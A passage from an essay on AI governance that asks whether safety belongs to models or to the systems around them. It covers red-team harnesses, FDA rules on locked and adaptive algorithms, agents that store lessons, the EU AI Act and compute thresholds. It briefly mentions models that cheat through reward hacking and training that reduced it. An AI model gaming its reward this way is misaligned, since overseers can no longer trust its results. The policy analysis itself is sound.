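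The argument is convincing for misuse, its main subject. Narayanan and Kapoor think it also applies, though less strongly, to many accidents and cases of reward hacking. They make an exception for content that is harmful regardless of its use, and they don't regard testing or aligning models as useless. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Gray Swan's results support Cullen on reward hacking, since training clearly made some models much less likely to cheat in the same environment. In the phishing example, though, the model would still lack the missing context however well a developer trained it.

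Responsibility is easier to assign if safety is a property of models, because a developer would then be liable only when its guarantee failed. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is one reason the idea has lasted, but they describe responsibility for misuse in practice as extremely messy. They refer to the principle of the least-cost avoider, which puts responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

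The shopping agent quoted a customer the wrong refund because of a stored lesson. A shop running such an agent could probably fix the fault most easily by deleting the lesson, unless the company that supplied the memory system had given it no way to inspect what was stored. If the same model misread refund policies in every shop, its developer would be better placed to fix the fault. Knowing whether the model is an optimizer doesn't help in either case. Calling it passive could even mislead people by suggesting that whoever typed the last request must have caused the result.

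The useful boundary for prediction depends on what is about to change. Someone who plans to draw 100 times as many samples needs to know about the evaluator, because rare flaws in the score will matter more. Someone who plans to replace the model needs results for both models in the same harness. OpenAI would have learned little from testing a single agent about what a large group of them would do once they found a way to communicate.

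Testers face a practical version of the same problem, since they have to choose a harness. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to find out what a determined attacker could do with a model instead of asking whether anyone can misuse it, since the answer to that is always yes. To give an early warning, testers would build the strongest attack they can, with tools and several steps. Developers have little reason to do this well, because they might discover a danger that they can't remove by changing the model, so the essay recommends that outside groups lead the work. A strong harness gives a better idea than a plain chat window of the upper limit on what an attacker could do, but testers may still build a stronger one.

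### "Locked" algorithms and growing memories

In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper on medical software that uses machine learning. It called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. It defined an adaptive algorithm as one that changes its behaviour through a defined learning process.

Whether an agent is locked depends on what counts as its input. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to sort scans by urgency. On Monday the agent marks a scan as routine, a doctor corrects it, and the agent saves a lesson. On Tuesday it receives an identical scan and marks it as urgent. The agent isn't locked if only the scan counts as input, but if everything the network reads counts, the new lesson has changed the input and the network may still be locked.

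The definition can separate locked from adaptive software only if "input" means what arrives from outside for the present case, which is how the table applies it. On the broader reading, where stored information also counts as input, even a program that retrains its network every night is locked, because the same program with the same stored weights and the same scan gives the same result.

| System | Same request, same result | Unchanged by use |
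|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with fixed weights | Yes | Yes |
| Language model that samples its answers, with no memory | No | Yes |
| Agent that saves a lesson after each case | No | No |
| TTT-Discover, which trains on the problem | No | No |

The model in the second row falls between the FDA's two categories because its answers vary but it doesn't learn. The agent in the third row fails both conditions, although its weights are fixed. Even without a memory store, an agent can behave differently because of what it did earlier. For example, if someone asks the README agent for a diagram twice, the agent finds the first diagram on the disk during the second run.

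A hospital could come close to locking such an agent by fixing the model version, the harness and the sampling settings, and making the store of lessons read-only, but it would then lose the benefit of new corrections. The 2019 paper was a nonbinding proposal for comment. In December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance that allows for planned changes through what it calls predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

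A plan for the scan agent might allow new lessons about image quality but not about which patients to put first. It might also require the agent to pass a fixed set of test scans before any lesson takes effect. PACE already tests proposed code changes in a similar way. The test scans would not catch a bad lesson about a rare condition that none of them showed.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". An explanatory passage in the Act describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system change during use. The word "may" means that a system doesn't have to adapt for the Act to apply, so a company can't avoid the Act on the grounds that its model's weights are fixed.

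The explanatory passage doesn't mention weights. An agent that writes lessons from its own cases and uses them later seems to fit the description, though a lawyer could argue that storing text isn't learning. The distinction could matter for high-risk uses, because the Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later decisions. A store of written lessons can create that feedback loop if the agent records its own mistaken judgement as a rule.

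### Thresholds based on training compute

Other rules use a single number, the amount of computation used in training, which developers know before release. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A US executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

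The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that run-time computation undermines such thresholds. He suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in run-time computation is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold, would gain 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 tenfold steps if a user gave it 10,000 times the usual computation per question. It would then perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, well above both thresholds, although its weights had not changed.

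The figure of 0.7 is in the right range for board games. In Jones's work on Hex, ten times the training reduced the search needed by a factor of fifteen, which gives a figure of about 0.85. But Jones varied the search by a factor of 512 at most, and Ord acknowledges that many methods reach a plateau that no amount of extra computation can overcome. The example is therefore more useful as a warning about the thresholds than as a forecast for any particular model.

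The cost of running a model for longer is less of a safeguard than it appears. Ord's rough figures for a model like GPT-4 are 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Using 100,000 times as many tokens on one question would take 10⁸ tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the number in the training data. Doing this for every customer would be ruinously expensive, but someone with a single dangerous question would need to do it only once.

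Heavy run-time computation also reduces some risks. If each task needs 100 times the computation, a company releasing a new model can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. Stolen weights are worth less too, because the thief still has to pay to run them. But these advantages shrink if developers use the extra computation internally and train the next model on the results, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. Ord points out that outsiders might then not know how capable the best models had become.

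Regulators could also count run-time computation, but Ord explains that the combined threshold would then depend on how somebody uses a model, whereas a training threshold identifies dangerous models themselves. Ord considers a compromise that also covers models above a lower training threshold if their developers have trained them to benefit from long reasoning. This would cover the model in the example, but it is more complicated and leaves more room for argument about which models qualify.

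Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria include a model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. That comes closer to assessing the system that will run, but a user can still add a new tool or a much larger search after the Commission's assessment.
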